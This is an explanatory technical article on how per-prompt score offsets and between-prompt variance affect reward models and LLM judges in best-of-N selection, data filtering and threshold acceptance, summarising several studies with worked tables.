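Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change ranking accuracy or best-of-N choices. This constant, or offset, can differ from prompt to prompt, and the preference pairs fit every set of offsets equally well. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

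Here are invented scores for three responses to each of three prompts. The between-prompt share is the fraction of the pooled variance that comes from differences between the prompts' average scores.

| | Model S | Model T | Model T with offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 0, −1 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Prompt 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Prompt 3 | −8, −8, −8 | 1, 0, −1 | −7, −8, −9 |
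| Pooled variance | 42.7 | 0.67 | 43.3 |
| Variance within prompts | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Between-prompt share | 100% | 0% | 98% |

Model S has 64 times the pooled variance of Model T but can't rank any of the responses. Adding offsets to T's scores can raise their pooled variance to about that of S without changing any ranking.

Offsets also affect Razin and colleagues' normalised reward variance, which is roughly the within-prompt share. It would be 1 for T without offsets and 0.02 with them. If a developer trained a policy on scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, the offsets would shrink T's margins to about an eighth of their size, and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy would become relatively stronger.

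Ensembles have a similar problem. *Helping or Herding?* points out that taking the median or minimum of several reward models' scores is meaningless if the models have different offsets. If one model's offset on a prompt is far below the others', its score is the minimum for every response and the other models have no influence. To fix this, the paper adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same penalty. The penalty makes the models' scores comparable but adds no information about which prompts have better responses.

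### How much of the spread lies between prompts?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the between-prompt share for reward models and for human ratings of the same responses. Their estimate corrects for the small number of responses per prompt, so it can fall slightly below zero.

| Dataset | Human helpfulness ratings | Reward models and judges |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34–0.64 (six models) |
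| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45–0.65 (eighteen models) |

On HelpSteer2, a third to two thirds of the variance in the models' scores lies between prompts, but almost none of the variance in people's ratings does. The gap is less certain on HelpSteer, where only one person rated each response. Random rating error lowers the between-prompt share of variance in human ratings, and correcting for it raises that share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the ratings. The two datasets also differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures, so it isn't clear why the human shares differ so much.

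A prompt's average score can be partly predicted from its text, even though preference pairs don't determine that average. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. Using only the prompt's text, their simple linear predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variance in a reward model's average scores on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. They offer two speculative explanations: a reward model may generalise better if it uses one scale for all prompts, since it sees many prompts in training but few responses to each, and refusals may get low scores whatever the prompt.

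Even if a prompt's average score is predictable, it may have little to do with quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length, all 17 models they tested scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings were nearly the same for both halves.

They also rescored the responses after replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction. Scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to the same prompt are similar. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between the models' average scores for each prompt and people's average ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So scores can cluster by prompt even when the prompt averages are almost unrelated to quality.

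### What happens when developers remove it

If the spread between prompts were only arbitrary offsets, removing it would improve comparisons between responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 1,512 HelpSteer responses to 378 prompts. For each prompt, they generated 12 other responses with two small language models and subtracted the average score of those 12 from each original response's score. This leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. They then kept the top-scoring 30% of all responses.

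With the original scores, the six reward models selected responses with average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Subtracting the prompt averages lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest loss. The subtraction replaced half of its selected responses, which had an average rating of 3.31, with others that averaged 2.65. Its overall average therefore fell by 0.33, half of the 0.66-point difference. Many of the original selections came from prompts where most of the responses were good, and the scores no longer reflected this advantage after the subtraction.

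Results were similar on other tasks. On prompts with checkable instructions, the share of selected answers that followed the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, quality fell for five of the six models, though one of those drops was within the margin of error.

The original scores also left room for improvement between prompts. Choosing the best number of responses from each prompt, while keeping each model's own ranking within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the remaining ranking errors would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. For this kind of selection, identifying the prompts with good responses mattered far more than improving the ranking within each prompt.

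A training experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski supports this. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, some on the full ratings and some only on the rating differences within each prompt. Among the larger of these models, those trained only on differences had slightly higher ranking accuracy on new prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts had a lower average rating (3.23 against 3.35).

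It is still unknown whether better selection leads to a better policy. In a preliminary test, a policy trained on data selected with the original scores performed about as well as one trained on data selected with the adjusted scores, and neither clearly beat the untrained policy. Selecting across prompts also changes the mix of prompt types in the training data, which a developer may not want.

### Is a low between-prompt share a good sign?

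Of the nine reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, the one with the lowest share selected responses with a lower average rating than the best model did. A developer might prefer that model because the models' shares are higher than people's. Choosing the model with the highest RewardBench accuracy also fell short, as did one other selection rule, and the three shortfalls ranged from 0.04 to 0.09 points.

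The rule fits some of their other data better. Among the six main reward models, the rank correlation between a model's share on HelpSteer and the quality of the responses it selected there is −0.83, so models with lower shares tended to select better responses. But the two models with the lowest shares, ArmoRM and DPA-Mistral-7B, had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which could explain both their low shares and their good selections. The correlation is only −0.26 when the shares are measured on HelpSteer2 instead.

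Comparing reward models that differ only in their training objective avoids this problem. The table shows results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, all trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. For "shuffled averages", the researchers randomly reassigned average ratings among the pairs but kept the rating difference within each pair.

| Training objective | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer | Accuracy within prompts | Average rating of selected responses |
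|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratings | 0.33 | 0.45 | 68.1% | 3.22 |
| Shuffled averages | 0.20 | 0.55 | 66.4% | 3.14 |
| Rating differences only | 0.46 | 0.60 | 65.0% | 3.16 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.54 | 0.71 | 66.8% | 3.04 |

The Bradley–Terry models had the highest shares on both datasets and made the worst selections, although their accuracy within prompts was similar to the others'. This fits the idea that pairwise training leaves some useless variation between prompts. But the models trained on shuffled averages had the lowest share on HelpSteer2, closest to the human figure of about zero, yet they selected worse responses than the models trained on full ratings. Shuffling reduced the spread between prompts but also made it less informative.

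The between-prompt share also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing all the scores in a dataset with their ranks leaves every selection unchanged, except where there are ties. But on HelpSteer2 it raises the share from 0.57 to 0.68 for DPA-Mistral-7B and from 0.32 to 0.46 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used as a judge. Because the share can change this much while the selections stay the same, it can't reliably measure how well a model selects.

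### Good correlation overall, poor choices within prompts

Variation between prompts can also make a judge look better at choosing responses than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated with the dataset's reference labels at 0.47 across all responses, but at 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-scoring response to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

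About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. The overall correlation combines the correlations at the two levels:

overall = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt correlation + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt correlation

The within-prompt term is 0.22 × 0.27, or about 0.06, so most of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts have better responses. A judge with the same between-prompt correlation but no ability to choose among responses to the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

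The judge's coarse scores made its choices worse. It used only about 20 different scores and tied on 67% of response pairs, so many of its choices were random. Landesberg also had the judge compare responses directly. In choices between two responses, this raised the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved from 21% to 61%, although the test included 500 easy pairs. In a small test with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring the responses separately.

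Overall correlation can be useful for comparing judges. In a further test, ranking five judges by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of their choices, while ranking by within-prompt correlation reversed two of them. But overall correlation was always higher than within-prompt correlation, and developers can raise it without improving any choices. Recalibrating the scores with an order-preserving function increased it by 23% on average, while the quality of the choices hardly changed.

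Within-prompt figures can also mislead if the responses are unrealistic. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. A developer who plans to choose among similar responses from one policy should test the judge on such responses.

### Which spread matters for which use?

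| Use | Effect of adding an offset to each prompt | Spread that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | None | Within prompts |
| Policy training that subtracts each prompt's average score | None, unless the scores are also divided by a pooled standard deviation | Within prompts |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None | Within prompts |
| Keeping the top 30% of a dataset | Changes the selection | Within and between prompts |
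| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Changes which responses pass | Within and between prompts |

Fixed thresholds are the most demanding case because they depend on the scores' zero point as well as their order. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that accepted 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds accepted 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses for five of the six models. The accepted HelpSteer2 responses had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, similar to those in HelpSteer, so the higher acceptance rate may partly reflect better responses. But a developer who needs a particular amount of data would still have to reset the threshold for each new dataset.

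Labels that are comparable across prompts can give a reward model information that preference pairs lack. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on feedback from people's follow-up messages to chatbots, which they sorted into four levels from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. This training gave their 8-billion-parameter model no clear advantage in the HelpSteer test, where the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main models.

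Another option is to collect preferences between responses to different prompts, since these depend on the prompts' offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that such pairs differ more in quality on average than pairs from one prompt, which should make them easier to label correctly. That assumes people can judge quality on one scale across prompts, which may be hard when one response is a poem and the other is a tax calculation.
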